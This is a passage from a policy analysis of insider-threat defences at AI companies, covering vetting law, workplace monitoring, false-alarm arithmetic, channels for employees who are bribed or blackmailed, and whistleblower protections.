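Several laws restrict what a private employer in the United States may ask, so it cannot use all of the government's questions. These laws protect some of the facts that the critical-path model treats as warning signs.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act applies when an employer buys a background report from an outside firm, whether or not the report covers credit. The employer must tell the person in writing and get their written permission. Before it rejects or dismisses someone because of the report, it must give them a copy and a chance to dispute mistakes. California bars credit checks for most jobs but exempts some positions with access to trade secrets.

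Disability law rules out much of the model's first step. Under the Americans with Disabilities Act, an employer may not ask an applicant about medical or psychiatric conditions before making a conditional offer. After the offer, it may ask only if it asks everyone entering the same kind of job. Once the person has started work, such questions must relate to the job and serve a business necessity. Alcoholism can count as a disability, but the employer may hold an alcoholic to the same standards of conduct as everyone else. A manager can therefore act on missed shifts or broken security rules without diagnosing the cause.

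The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers from requiring or requesting a lie detector test. One exception allows a test during an investigation into a specific loss, such as a theft, if the employer has reasonable grounds to suspect the employee and follows strict procedures. This exception would not cover routine screening of engineers.

Nationality causes the most difficulty for AI companies. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act prohibits discrimination based on national origin, and the Immigration and Nationality Act forbids most employers to prefer citizens over other protected workers unless a law, regulation or government contract requires it. But US export rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign national as an export to that person's country, even if it happens inside the United States, so the company may need a licence before that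 employee can do the work. The export rules generally treat permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum like citizens, so they do not justify a citizens-only hiring policy.

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its models. Just Security reports that Anthropic could not screen its users by nationality, so it suspended access worldwide. It also shut out its own foreign employees. The department lifted the controls on 30 June. About 70 per cent of leading AI researchers in the United States were born or educated abroad, according to a 2023 estimate quoted in the article. A company that treated foreign birth as a warning sign could place most of its best researchers under suspicion. The article favours the approach of existing defence-export rules, under which nationality alone does not bar access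 and the employer looks at a person's contacts and conduct.

State privacy law also complicates vetting. When a California employer commissions an investigative report on an applicant, it must describe the inquiry, obtain consent and let the applicant ask for a copy. A witness from the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that these requirements can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, because a counterintelligence assessment should not go to its subject. Just Security suggests that the government could keep the sensitive material and send the company only a recommendation, or that Congress could override the state procedures for a small set of AI jobs.

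That arrangement would solve the company's problem, but an employee who lost their job because of a secret recommendation could not correct a mistaken identity or explain an innocent contact. Any such scheme would need to let employees appeal to someone who can see the file.

### Watching behaviour at work

Monitoring tracks what people do once they have access. Its basic tool is the access log, a record of who opened, copied or changed something and when. Logs rarely prevent harm, but investigators can use them to reconstruct it, as Google did when it searched Ding's past network activity. AI companies also need to log the use of internal models, because employees can obtain sensitive information from a model without opening the files that contain it. Just Security recommends recording both the prompts and the answers.

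Software can search the logs for unusual activity. It compares a person's activity with their own past behaviour or with that of colleagues in similar jobs, and raises an alert when the difference is large, for example when an engineer suddenly downloads documents from another team's project. This is difficult in research, where people change projects, work through the night before a deadline and read widely as part of their job. A new employee has no history to compare with. If someone copies a little each week, the software may classify the copying as normal.

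A company can create decoy files or credentials that nobody has a legitimate reason to use, and set up an alert for any use of them. The alert is easier to interpret than an unusual download, because ordinary work should never trigger it. Someone still has to investigate, since a curious employee or an automated search tool can open a decoy innocently. Decoys also won't detect a thief who takes only the files he uses every day.

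Information from outside the computer system can help interpret an alert. In guidance reproduced by Thiergart and colleagues, NIST, the US standards agency, says that workplace conflict and continuing disgruntlement often precede some kinds of insider crime, so HR records can help a company focus its monitoring. NIST adds that using the records this way raises serious privacy concerns and that lawyers should be involved. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether monitoring is feasible in California and Illinois, which have strict privacy laws.

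Colleagues sometimes know about things that monitoring software misses. Shaw and Sellers cite research on insider attacks in the financial sector, in which the planning was noticeable in 37 per cent of cases, so watching for it could not have helped in the other 63 per cent. In 31 per cent of the attacks somebody else had specific information about the insider's plans or activities. Coworkers were among those people in 64 per cent of such cases, so a coworker knew something in about one attack in five. *Seven Science-Based Commandments for Understanding and Countering Insider Threats* attributes most failures to prevent or detect insider incidents to human behaviour, such as slow reporting of a colleague's conduct, rather than to weak technology.

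### Why most flags point to honest people

Even an accurate detection system will mostly flag innocent employees when the behaviour it looks for is rare. Suppose a company has 5,000 employees, five of whom are compromised. Its system flags 90 per cent of the compromised employees and 2 per cent of the honest ones. These numbers are invented, and the detection rate is probably higher than a real system would achieve.

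| | Compromised | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 4.5 | 99.9 | 104.4 |
| Not flagged | 0.5 | 4,895.1 | 4,895.6 |
| Total | 5 | 4,995 | 5,000 |

On average, the system flags 4.5 of the five compromised employees and about 100 of the 4,995 honest ones. About 4.3 per cent of flagged employees are therefore compromised, which is 43 times the rate among all employees, but the other 96 per cent or so are honest.

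Catching more of the compromised employees barely changes this. If the system found all five, the share of flagged people who were compromised would rise only to 4.8 per cent. Reducing false alarms has a much greater effect. If the false-alarm rate fell from 2 per cent to 0.2 per cent, the system would flag about ten honest people, and 31 per cent of everyone flagged would be compromised.

A second check can also raise the share of flagged employees who are compromised. If the company examined the 104 flagged people with another method of the same accuracy, about four compromised and two honest employees would remain flagged, so two in three would be compromised. This works only if the two methods make different mistakes. If both react to foreign travel, the second will flag the same honest travellers as the first and provide no new evidence about them.

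False alarms add up when checks are repeated. If a system with a 2 per cent false-alarm rate runs every month, and its mistakes are independent from one month to the next, it will flag more than a fifth of honest staff at least once in a year. In practice, the mistakes will probably fall repeatedly on the same people, such as those with family abroad, irregular hours or unusual research interests.

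A flag therefore justifies a closer look, but it is a poor reason to punish someone. A company that suspended everyone flagged in the example would suspend about 22 honest employees for each compromised one. It can instead start with steps that do little harm to an innocent person. Before anyone questions the employee, an analyst can check whether a new project explains the downloads or whether a manager approved the trip. Few people need to know the employee's name at that stage. Stronger measures should wait for a different kind of evidence, unless the possible loss is so serious and immediate that the company has to pause the person's access while it checks.

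The system also misses an average of 0.5 compromised employees, and those it misses are likely to be the most careful. A clean result is therefore no reason to relax the limits on what a person can do alone.

### Closer surveillance or more support

One argument for closer surveillance is that a company that vets employees only before hiring them will miss anyone who is compromised later. The Defense Department's pilot programme found about 100 people with serious undisclosed problems who would otherwise have kept their access. Some AI employees can also do more damage in an afternoon than most defence contractors' staff could do in a year, and they know this when they accept the job. Aircraft pilots and bank traders accept close recording of their work for similar reasons.

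The argument against monitoring is that people react to being watched. Shaw and Sellers warn that aggressive investigations and badly handled interviews can push a troubled employee towards a hostile act. They also found that coworkers hold back concerns because they fear ruining a colleague's career or suffering retaliation. If employees learn that the security team treats every report as an accusation, they will stop talking to it, and the company will lose information that its software cannot replace.

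In 2016, Andrew Moore and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University's CERT Division tested part of this idea. They distinguished negative incentives, such as restrictions, monitoring and punishment, from positive ones that give employees a reason to care about the organisation. They examined a few past incidents and surveyed organisations about their working conditions and their experience of insider misbehaviour. Perceived organisational support, which is employees' belief that their employer values their work and cares about their wellbeing, seemed to be the most important of the conditions they studied. Organisations with more of it reported less insider misbehaviour.

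The finding is plausible, but the evidence is weak. The survey was small and exploratory, and it measured support and incidents at the same time, so the cause could run the other way. An organisation that has just had an incident may tighten its rules and leave staff feeling less supported. Good management could also both reduce incidents and make staff feel supported. Most misbehaviour at work has nothing to do with foreign intelligence. Feeling valued may keep an engineer who was passed over for promotion from taking revenge, but it may not help much when a stranger threatens his parents.

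The two positions conflict less if a company is clear about what it monitors. Detailed logs of who accesses the model weights are easy to justify, apply equally to everyone with access, and reveal little about anyone's private life. Reading personal messages or scoring employees on their moods and friendships is much more intrusive, and because so few employees are compromised, it will mostly cast suspicion on honest people. A company can monitor its most sensitive systems closely, tell staff about it, and stay out of their private lives unless it has a specific reason to ask.

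Monitoring debts and other private troubles is the difficult case, because a recruiter would exploit them. In the Defense Department pilot, more than a fifth of the employees had not reported such troubles. Some may have forgotten them or thought them trivial. Others may have expected to lose their clearance if they reported them, and a more powerful system for finding secrets does not change that expectation.

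## What makes it safe for employees to report that they are being bribed or blackmailed?

An employee can risk reporting a bribe or a threat when they expect reporting to harm them less than obeying would. Their employer controls only some of that harm. It can decide whether the employee keeps their job, but prosecutors decide whom to charge, immigration officials decide who may stay in the country, and the employer can't stop a blackmailer from phoning the employee's spouse. The employer therefore has to promise only what it can control, keep that promise, and explain its limits before the employee says anything they might regret.

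### The cost of disclosing and the cost of complying

An employee under pressure to hand over protected files can report the pressure or comply. Each choice has an expected harm, which is the sum of the possible harms, each multiplied by its probability. Reporting brings shame and may lead to the employee losing their job and perhaps their visa, or being prosecuted for what they have already done. Complying encourages further demands and risks a penalty if the employee is caught.

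Tom, the engineer with the gambling debt, faces this choice after he has sold the slide deck and the caller asks for a protected file. Suppose he puts these invented values on his prospects:

| Cost to Tom | No promise from his employer | Credible promise |
|---|---|---|
| Losing his job ($500,000) | 80% chance: $400,000 | 10% chance: $50,000 |
| Prosecution over the slides ($1 million) | 10% chance: $100,000 | 10% chance: $100,000 |
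| Shame | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| **Total cost of disclosing** | **$550,000** | **$200,000** |
| Further demands | $150,000 | $150,000 |
| Penalty for theft ($1.5 million) | 20% chance: $300,000 | 20% chance: $300,000 |
| **Total cost of complying** | **$450,000** | **$450,000** |

Without a promise, complying costs Tom $100,000 less than disclosing, but with one it costs him $250,000 more. The caller can still threaten to tell the employer about the slides, but Tom can tell the employer first and knows roughly what will happen if he does.

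Disclosing can cost Tom less than complying even if he is not sure that his employer will keep its word. If he thinks it will do so with probability *b*, his expected cost of disclosing is $550,000 minus $350,000 times *b*, which is less than the cost of complying once *b* exceeds about 29 per cent. That figure is specific to this example, but every employer has a threshold, and a single well-known case of a colleague who confessed and lost his job could push employees' trust below it.

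Better detection also encourages disclosure, because it raises the cost of complying. If the chance of catching Tom rose from 20 to 30 per cent, complying would cost him $600,000, and he would do better to disclose even without a promise. A harsher penalty has the same effect only if the company spares people who report. If it punishes them as severely as it punishes thieves, the cost of disclosing rises along with the cost of complying.

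The promise does much less to encourage reporting once an employee has done serious harm. Suppose Tom hands over the file and then thinks about confessing. He now sees a 60 per cent chance of prosecution for theft, which would cost him $1.5 million. Even with the promise, his expected cost of disclosing is $1 million, more than twice that of staying silent. A company that wants to hear from people like Tom has to make reporting attractive in the first weeks, when they have little to confess.

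Tom could also refuse the caller and tell nobody. The caller might be bluffing, since carrying out his threat would end his hold over Tom. But the company would not find out about the attempt, and the caller could move on to one of Tom's colleagues.

Frightened people rarely make calculations like these, and some threats have nothing to do with the job. If a foreign government has threatened an engineer's parents, a promise that he will keep his job does little for him, and reporting might put them in more danger. His employer can at least remove his access, so that he can truthfully say he is no longer able to do what the government demands. The promise matters more to an engineer on a work visa than to Tom, because dismissal could leave her only weeks to find another sponsor or leave the country.

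### Two employees who reported an approach

In July 2020 Egor Kriuchkov, a Russian, sent a WhatsApp message to an employee of Tesla's Nevada factory whom he had met years earlier. He travelled to Nevada, went sightseeing with the man for a few days, and made his proposal over dinner and many drinks on 3 August, according to *The FBI broke up a Russian hacker plot to extort millions* (Pressman, 2020). The employee would install data-stealing software while Kriuchkov's group distracted Tesla with an attack on its network. The group hoped to extort $4 million.

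The employee reported Kriuchkov. Pressman writes that the employee called the FBI, but the U.S. Department of Justice's *Russian National Pleads Guilty to Conspiracy to Introduce Malware* says he told the company, which "promptly contacted the FBI". He then recorded more meetings at the FBI's request, The Independent reported. Agents arrested Kriuchkov on 22 August. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Russian National Arrested for Conspiracy to Introduce Malware* put the promised bribe at $1 million, but the judge later put it at $500,000. The employee had haggled over his fee during a recorded meeting, which may explain the difference. Kriuchkov received a ten-month sentence and had to pay about $14,825 for the time Tesla spent investigating, according to SecurityWeek's *Russian to be Deported After Failed Tesla Ransomware Plot*.

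Tesla passed the report on quickly, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that the arrest was "much appreciated". Neither the prosecutors nor these press reports describe how the company treated the employee afterwards. He was a Russian immigrant, and an employer that regarded its Russian-born staff as suspects would have given him a good reason to keep quiet about a Russian acquaintance.

In July 2025, a stranger claiming to represent Medusa, a criminal group that breaks into organisations and demands a ransom, contacted the BBC's cyber correspondent, Joe Tidy, on the messaging app Signal. According to Tidy's *You'll never need to work again*, the stranger offered him 15 per cent of any ransom in return for access through his laptop, then raised the offer to 25 per cent, with a deposit of half a bitcoin, or about $55,000. Dataconomy covered the story that September in *Medusa gang offered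 BBC reporter share of ransom* (2025).

Tidy consulted a senior editor and then played along to see how such deals work. After three days he decided he needed the BBC's security experts, but it was Sunday morning, so he planned to speak to his team on Monday. The contact lost patience before then. Every minute or so, Tidy's phone received a new request to approve a login to his BBC account, and accepting any of them would have let the group in. He called the security team, and they agreed to disconnect him from every BBC system as a precaution. The BBC later restored his access with extra protection.

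Even this considerate response left Tidy, a journalist, without email or internal tools for a time, but it may also have helped him. He told the contact that he was locked out. The contact insisted that the offer still stood, but deleted his own account after a few days without a reply from Tidy.

Neither man had given the criminals any access when he told his employer about them, so he had nothing to confess and very little to lose by reporting. Their cases show that an employer can act on a report without harming the person who made it, but they offer almost no guidance on reaching someone in Tom's position. Both men also stayed in contact with a criminal, one under the FBI's direction and the other for a news story that an editor knew about. An ordinary employee who keeps a recruiter talking to collect evidence has no such backing and could look like an accomplice.

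### Immunity for mistakes in aviation

US aviation has had a non-punitive reporting scheme since 1975. The regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), wanted pilots, mechanics and others to report hazards, including their own mistakes. They had little reason to confess to an agency that could suspend their licences, so the FAA arranged for NASA to receive the reports through the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA removes the names and sends the identifying part of the form back to the reporter as a time-stamped receipt. The FAA has committed not to seek the reports or use them to punish anyone, except where they concern crimes or accidents.

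The FAA may still hear about a violation from somebody else. It can then find that the person broke the rules, but under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) it imposes no civil penalty or suspension if the person meets four conditions:

1. The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
2. It did not involve a criminal offence, an accident, or conduct showing a lack of qualification or competence.
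3. The FAA has not found, in any earlier enforcement action, that the person committed a violation in the five years before the incident.
4. The person can prove that they sent NASA a written report within ten days of the violation, or of the date when they became aware of it or should have.

The scheme excludes crimes. If a report describes one, NASA sends it to the Justice Department and the FAA with the reporter's name. NASA tells people not to submit reports of crimes, and gives hijacking, bomb threats and drug running as examples.

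Tom would fail the first condition because he sold the slides on purpose, and he might fail the second. The aviation rules are a better model for an engineer who accidentally puts a password in public code. An AI company can still copy the aviation practice of having someone outside the organization receive reports, publishing the exact conditions in advance, and issuing dated receipts.

A company cannot copy the anonymity of aviation reporting, because it needs to know who is being blackmailed in order to protect its files. An airport can repaint a confusing runway marking without knowing which pilot misread it. The ten-day limit encourages quick reports, but it would leave a coerced employee with no reason to come forward after the deadline. Protection for that employee should last until the company discovers the matter by itself.

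The FAA says that nobody has breached the system's confidentiality under NASA's management. If pilots believe this, it probably helps the scheme more than any wording in the rules. The FAA also says that using a third party brings in more reports, but it offers no comparison to support this.

### Duties and credit for people with US clearances

People with security clearances face a problem much closer to Tom's, since the government expects foreign intelligence services to approach them. Two directives from 2017 cover what clearance holders must report and how officials should judge the information.

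*Reporting Requirements for Personnel with Access to Classified Information* (2017), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence known as SEAD 3, requires clearance holders to report any unofficial contact with a known or suspected foreign intelligence service. They must also report attempts to get classified or other legally protected information from them by blackmail, coercion or enticement, including who made the approach, how, and what they wanted. Arrests and debts more than 120 days overdue must be reported too, and people with top-secret access must report unusual gains of $10,000 or more. Anyone who fails to report can lose their clearance. Agencies may pass reports to law enforcement, so people who report under SEAD 3 can't count on secrecy.

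The adjudicative guidelines, SEAD 4, govern what happens to the person's clearance. Under them, hiding something can be a security concern in itself, because the secret gives others a way to apply pressure. The Security Executive Agent lists several circumstances that can count in a person's favour:

- They made a prompt, good-faith effort to correct a concealment before anyone confronted them with the facts.
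- They took positive steps to reduce or remove their vulnerability to exploitation, manipulation or duress.
- They are getting financial counselling and the problem is coming under control, or they are keeping to a plan to repay their debts.
- Somebody pressured them into a crime, and that pressure has ended.
- They broke a security rule by accident and reported it promptly, with no evidence of compromise and no pattern of similar lapses.

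If Tom held a clearance, his hidden gambling losses would count against him. A repayment plan and an early confession would count for him, but he could not call the sale of the slides an accident. He could not know the result in advance, because the guidelines say only that these circumstances "could mitigate" a concern. ClearanceJobs, a trade publication, advises that early and honest self-reporting "may" help even when the conduct would otherwise disqualify someone.

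In the example's terms, that discretion keeps *b* low. In the Defense Department pilot, more than a fifth of employees had unreported damaging information, which suggests that many people stay silent even when they have a duty to report and a chance of leniency. The aviation scheme's promise is firm but covers only a small class of innocent mistakes, while the clearance system may give credit for reporting almost anything. An AI company could combine the two by making a firm promise to employees who report approaches, debts or minor lapses, and using discretion for anything worse.

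### A reporting channel for an AI company

Ordinary speak-up policies are not enough to make it safe for employees to report that they are being bribed or blackmailed. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) prohibits retaliation against anyone who reports suspected misconduct in good faith or refuses to take part in it, which should cover an engineer who turns down a bribe and reports it. But it sets out no leniency for someone who has already taken the money. Delaney and colleagues want companies to tell regulators whether targeted staff have a confidential channel. That channel also needs terms that a frightened person can understand.

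**Who receives the report.** The company should appoint two or three trained people outside the reporter's management line, or hire an outside firm. Recipients should have no say over discipline, and staff need a choice of recipient in case one of them is the problem. Someone with the authority to suspend access immediately also has to be available at night and at weekends. OpenAI aims to acknowledge reports within two business days, which is reasonable for most complaints, but Tidy's contact gave him until midnight on the Monday and did not wait that long.

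The people who receive a report should tell only those who have to act on it, and only what they need to know. Whoever suspends Tom's access needs to know his name but not that he gambles. They can tell his manager that the change is administrative. A blackmailer could use the records, so the company should keep them short, store them apart from ordinary HR files, and delete them when the law allows.

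**What earns protection.** The company should publish a list in advance, with examples. It might look like this:

| What the employee reports | What the company promises |
|---|---|
| An offer, threat or suspicious contact | No discipline, even if the suspicion proves wrong |
| Debt, addiction, an affair or pressure on family | No discipline for the problem itself; practical help; perhaps a temporary change of access |
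| A past minor offence, or an undeclared gift or paid call | No dismissal for what they disclose, if the report is truthful, complete and made before the company finds out |
| Minor internal material given to a recruiter | The same, if contact stops and the employee gives up the payment |
| Completed theft of weights, code or major research; sabotage; violence | No promise, though the company will take a voluntary report into account |
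| Harm that the employee intends to continue | No protection; the company acts at once |

The row on minor internal material matters most in Tom's case, but many companies would be reluctant to include it. If the company's promise excludes anyone who has handed over even one slide deck, the recruiter knows he only has to obtain one. The promise should exclude only things that would do serious damage outside the company, and the list should name them so that employees do not have to guess.

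Staff also need to know that they can report a vague concern. OpenAI's training has included the case of a stranger who befriends an employee at a playground and turns out to be a spy, according to Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies*. Employees at Anthropic and Google have received similar warnings. Most people who befriend an employee this way are not spies, so the company should record such a report as a contact rather than an accusation.

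The person receiving a report should first find out whether anyone is in immediate danger. Before asking for details, they should explain whom they work for, which matters the promise covers, and who else may learn about the report. They should also say that the employee can stop there and talk to their own lawyer at the company's expense, and that the employee's pay will continue if the company pauses their access. Many people will want to check how the terms would apply to them before giving a name. OpenAI's anonymous line lets its compliance team exchange messages with a reporter whose identity it does not know. A similar tool could let Tom describe a hypothetical engineer and ask how the company would treat him.

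The company can make its promise more believable by publishing how many people used the channel and how many of them kept their jobs. A small company may have to combine figures from several years so that nobody can identify the people who reported.

### Why lawyers and HR cannot promise secrecy or immunity

A company lawyer represents the company, even if the lawyer is kind to Tom. In the United States, legal privilege can keep outsiders from obtaining what an employee tells the company's lawyers. But the privilege belongs to the company, which may later waive it and give the interview notes to prosecutors. Lawyers therefore often begin interviews by telling the employee that they do not represent him. This is called an "Upjohn warning", after a 1981 Supreme Court case.

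What an employee tells HR is usually not legally privileged, and a court can order HR staff to hand over their notes or testify. The company may also have a legal duty to notify regulators or customers about a breach. In its policy, OpenAI promises discretion by restricting information to people with a strict need to know. Under its terms for the European Union, the company will not reveal a reporter's identity beyond authorised staff without consent, "except where disclosure is required by law".

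A company cannot grant an employee immunity from prosecution. It can often choose whether to call the police, and it can tell prosecutors that the employee came forward voluntarily, but prosecutors may still bring charges. A manager who promises to hide a crime could expose both himself and the company to prosecution. If he breaks that promise, the next employee in trouble will hear about it and may not come forward.

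An independent lawyer works for the employee alone. The company can retain a few outside lawyers in advance, pay for a first consultation, and agree in writing that the lawyers will not tell the company who has called. US professional rules generally allow someone else to pay a client's lawyer if the client consents and the payer does not interfere. The lawyer's duty of confidentiality has exceptions, such as preventing death or serious injury, and privilege does not cover advice that a client uses to commit a crime. Before the client makes a statement, the lawyer can still approach prosecutors without naming the client and try to get written terms on how they will use it.

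The drawback for the company is that a good defence lawyer may advise the employee to say nothing. Under SEAD 4, an adjudicator can excuse concealment caused by a lawyer's advice if the person cooperated fully once they knew they had to. A company can reduce the problem by agreeing that the lawyer may, with the client's consent, ask it to suspend the client's access without giving a reason. This makes the files safer while the lawyers negotiate.

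### Leniency and false reports

Critics of leniency can argue that an employee who knows he can confess to a paid call may be quicker to accept one. To prevent this, confessing should leave him better off than complying with the caller's demands but worse off than if he had never offended. Tom still loses an expected $200,000 by disclosing under the promise, so he would have done far better to refuse the first call. Making him give up what the caller paid also removes the profit.

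The existing schemes have similar limits. The FAA excludes deliberate violations and people with a recent record, while SEAD 4 gives credit for correcting a concealment before anyone raises it. An AI company could likewise protect a person once in five years and only before discovery. Some people will still take more risks because they know about the channel, which is a real drawback. But for a company with model weights to protect, a few more undeclared consulting calls would do much less harm than one engineer who believes he has no choice but to obey whoever is coercing him.

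Deliberately false reports are harder to deal with, because the company also has to welcome reports that are honest mistakes. A guilty employee might report a bribe offer or threat that never happened, to explain away suspicious activity he expects the company to find. A spy might confess to something small, gain the company's sympathy and carry on spying. An outsider could also have someone file a report to see how the security team reacts.

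A company can limit all three by treating protection from punishment as separate from trust. A self-report should never give anyone more access, and it should lead to the same checks and pause whether or not the recipient believes the employee. Investigators can compare the details that SEAD 3 asks for, such as dates, names, electronic addresses and the information the outsider wanted, with messages and payment records. Protection should lapse if the employee knowingly lied or left out something important, just as OpenAI's policy doesn't protect people who knowingly raise false concerns.

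A report that names a colleague as a fellow recruit needs more caution. It is easy to make and could ruin an innocent person, and a hostile service that wanted to remove a talented researcher might find a false accusation easier to arrange than a bribe. The company should protect the reporter for what he says about himself, and look for independent evidence before it acts against anyone else.

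## How can employees report crimes by colleagues or by the company?

Employees can report through a channel inside the company or go to a public authority, and the law protects them from retaliation for some of these reports. Whistleblowers usually have no wrongdoing of their own to confess, but they need protection from the person they accuse and a sufficiently independent investigator. A good internal channel can provide both when the accused is an ordinary colleague, but it is much less reliable when the accused runs the company.

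### A report about a colleague

Anna, another invented engineer, notices that her colleague Mark keeps copying restricted design documents from a project he doesn't work on. He may have a good reason, and if she is wrong she will still have to work with him. OpenAI's public Raising Concerns Policy, revised in January 2026, describes in detail what could happen to her report.

Anna can go to her manager, Compliance, HR, Legal or the security investigators, or use the anonymous Integrity Line. She does not need proof. OpenAI asks staff to report conduct even when they are unsure whether it counts as misconduct, and its examples include improper system access and moving internal information out of the company. She should note what she saw and when, but should not copy or remove any files. The policy treats taking documents out of the company's systems as theft unless the law protects it, so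 an employee who copies files as evidence against a colleague could also be investigated.

OpenAI says it has no access to metadata that would identify her if she uses the Integrity Line. What she reports may still identify her, for example if she describes what was on Mark's screen and only she sits close enough to see it. If she leaves out such details, the report may be too vague for the company to investigate.

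OpenAI confirms that the investigating team has no conflict of interest before assigning the case. For Mark, this should rule out the manager who approved his access and any friend of his in security.

The investigators should look for an innocent explanation before they speak to Mark, as they would after an alert from monitoring software. A guilty person who learns of the inquiry can delete files or leave the country, as Alzabarah did. If the access logs clear Mark, the matter can end there. Otherwise the investigators interview the people involved and decide whether Mark broke the law or company policy. They then discuss their findings with HR and agree with a manager on any discipline.

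OpenAI aims to update the reporter within 30 days. Anna may learn only that the company has resolved the matter, because it also has to protect Mark's privacy. For some complaints, such as harassment, the company may contact the reporter again 30 to 45 days after closing the case to ask about retaliation. The policy's examples of such complaints don't include theft, although Mark's friends could retaliate against Anna just as badly. If she thinks the investigators got it wrong, the policy doesn't give her a way to appeal.

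### When the accused is an executive

Suppose that the person copying the files is a senior executive. Every step becomes weaker.

| Step | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Intake | The recipient may depend on the executive for promotion or budget |
| Anonymity | So few people work closely with the executive that the details identify Anna |
| Conflict check | Whoever clears the investigators may also work for the executive |
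| Investigation | The executive has permission to open almost anything, so the logs look normal |
| Outcome | The investigators need a manager to agree on discipline, and few managers outrank the accused |
| Feedback | The company can cite confidentiality and tell Anna almost nothing |
| Appeal | Anna has nobody inside the company to turn to |

Under OpenAI's policy, the staff who handle a report decide whether to inform the board's Audit Committee about serious allegations. A firmer rule would send any allegation against an executive straight to an independent director and an outside law firm, who would have the authority to preserve the logs and suspend the executive's access. The company has to set this rule before a case begins, because afterward the people writing it may be working for the suspect.

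### What OpenAI's policy covers and protects

OpenAI's policy separates misconduct from AI safety concerns. Misconduct means breaking the law or company policy, or creating a health or safety risk at work, and it leads to an investigation. An AI safety concern is a good-faith worry that the company's technology could harm customers, outsiders or society, such as a gap in testing before a launch. Compliance reviews the concern with experts to check whether the right people made the decision with enough information, and can pass it to senior leaders or a board committee. OpenAI states that this review is not a formal investigation.

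That is a reasonable way to handle a dispute about whether a model is ready for release, but a poor way to handle an executive who hid test results. A company could be tempted to treat the second case as a difference of opinion too. Intentional violations of safety policy are misconduct, so an employee who suspects one should describe it as misconduct.

Contractors can use the policy too, but OpenAI asks them to go to their own employer first unless the matter is an emergency or involves OpenAI's employees. A similar rule at Coinbase would have directed an honest support agent to report suspicions to the outsourcing company whose workers were selling customer data.

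OpenAI's definition of retaliation includes firing, demoting or isolating someone, or reducing their responsibilities. It excludes honest feedback and performance management. The company needs that exception because employees who report a concern should still be accountable for poor work. However, a manager who retaliated against an employee would probably describe the retaliation as performance management.

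OpenAI's policy allows employees to report to any outside authority without telling the company first. Its examples include the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), Congress and the California attorney general, but not journalists or private safety organisations. OpenAI's confidentiality agreements still forbid current and former employees to reveal trade secrets, except in disclosures that the law protects (OpenAI, 2026).

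The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports employees of AI companies, has assessed both versions of the policy. It objected that the three-page 2024 version gave too much control to the legal team, whose duty is to the company, and did not commit the company to telling people what happened to their reports. According to AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), the 13-page revision wholly or partly addressed eight of AIWI's 13 recommendations, including three of the five it considered critical. OpenAI said it had begun the revision before it received AIWI's findings, so AIWI may not have caused the changes.

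AIWI still found no appeal process, no language making the promise against retaliation enforceable, and no public figures on how the channel performs. It was also unclear how independent Compliance is from executives. These criticisms concern the published text. OpenAI may do more in practice, but an employee deciding whether to accuse a vice-president has only the text to go on.

AIWI recommends talking to an independent lawyer before making a serious report internally. The advice is sound because whether the law protects the reporter at all can depend on who receives the report. AIWI supports it with research in which internal whistleblowers accounted for more than 90 per cent of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. This does not show that internal reporting is riskier, because most people may report internally first. If 95 of every 100 whistleblowers did so, a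 90 per cent share of the retaliation cases would mean that they faced retaliation less often than the other five.

### What other developers publish

OpenAI was the first leading AI developer to publish its whistleblowing policy, in October 2024. By January 2026, according to AIWI, Anthropic had published a policy for reporting breaches of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, but Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published their whistleblowing policies. Employees of those three companies can presumably read the internal rules, but applicants and outside experts cannot compare them.

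The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI gives developers a reason to publish their whistleblower policies. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, notes that the code's examples of a healthy risk culture include telling workers about the policy every year and making it easy to find, for instance on the company's website.

An employee's contract can take away protections that a company's reporting policy offers. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI in 2024, risked losing nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Anthropic renounced such clauses in its severance agreements in July 2024. Meta has enforced one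 against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director, and a British member of parliament said Wynn-Williams faced a $50,000 fine for each breach. Meta says she signed the agreement voluntarily.

### Which reports the law protects

Several laws protect whistleblowers at AI companies, but each covers different people, subjects and recipients.

| Law | Who can use it | What they can report | To whom |
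|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Employees who assess or manage serious AI risks | Catastrophic risks; breaches of the state's frontier AI law | Superiors, internal investigators, the attorney general, federal authorities |
| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | Employees in California | Suspected violations of law | Superiors, internal investigators, government |
| US Defend Trade Secrets Act | Any individual | Trade secrets, in order to report a suspected violation of law | Government officials or a lawyer, in confidence |
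| EU whistleblower directive | Current and former staff, contractors, applicants and others | Breaches of EU law in listed areas, including the AI Act | The employer or an authority; the public in limited cases |
| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act (not yet law) | Current and former employees and contractors | Security lapses, violations of federal law, serious dangers from AI | Superiors, internal investigators, regulators, Congress |

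SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage. The definition in Counsel Stack's *California § 1107* (2025) covers the storage of a model as well as its development and use, so an employee might be able to report badly protected weights if the likely result of a theft were severe enough.

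The employee must also be responsible for assessing or managing AI risks, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. This would probably exclude Anna. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed the law. The changes included removing contractors, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The Coinbase case suggests that this was a mistake, since contractors may be the first to see other contractors taking bribes.

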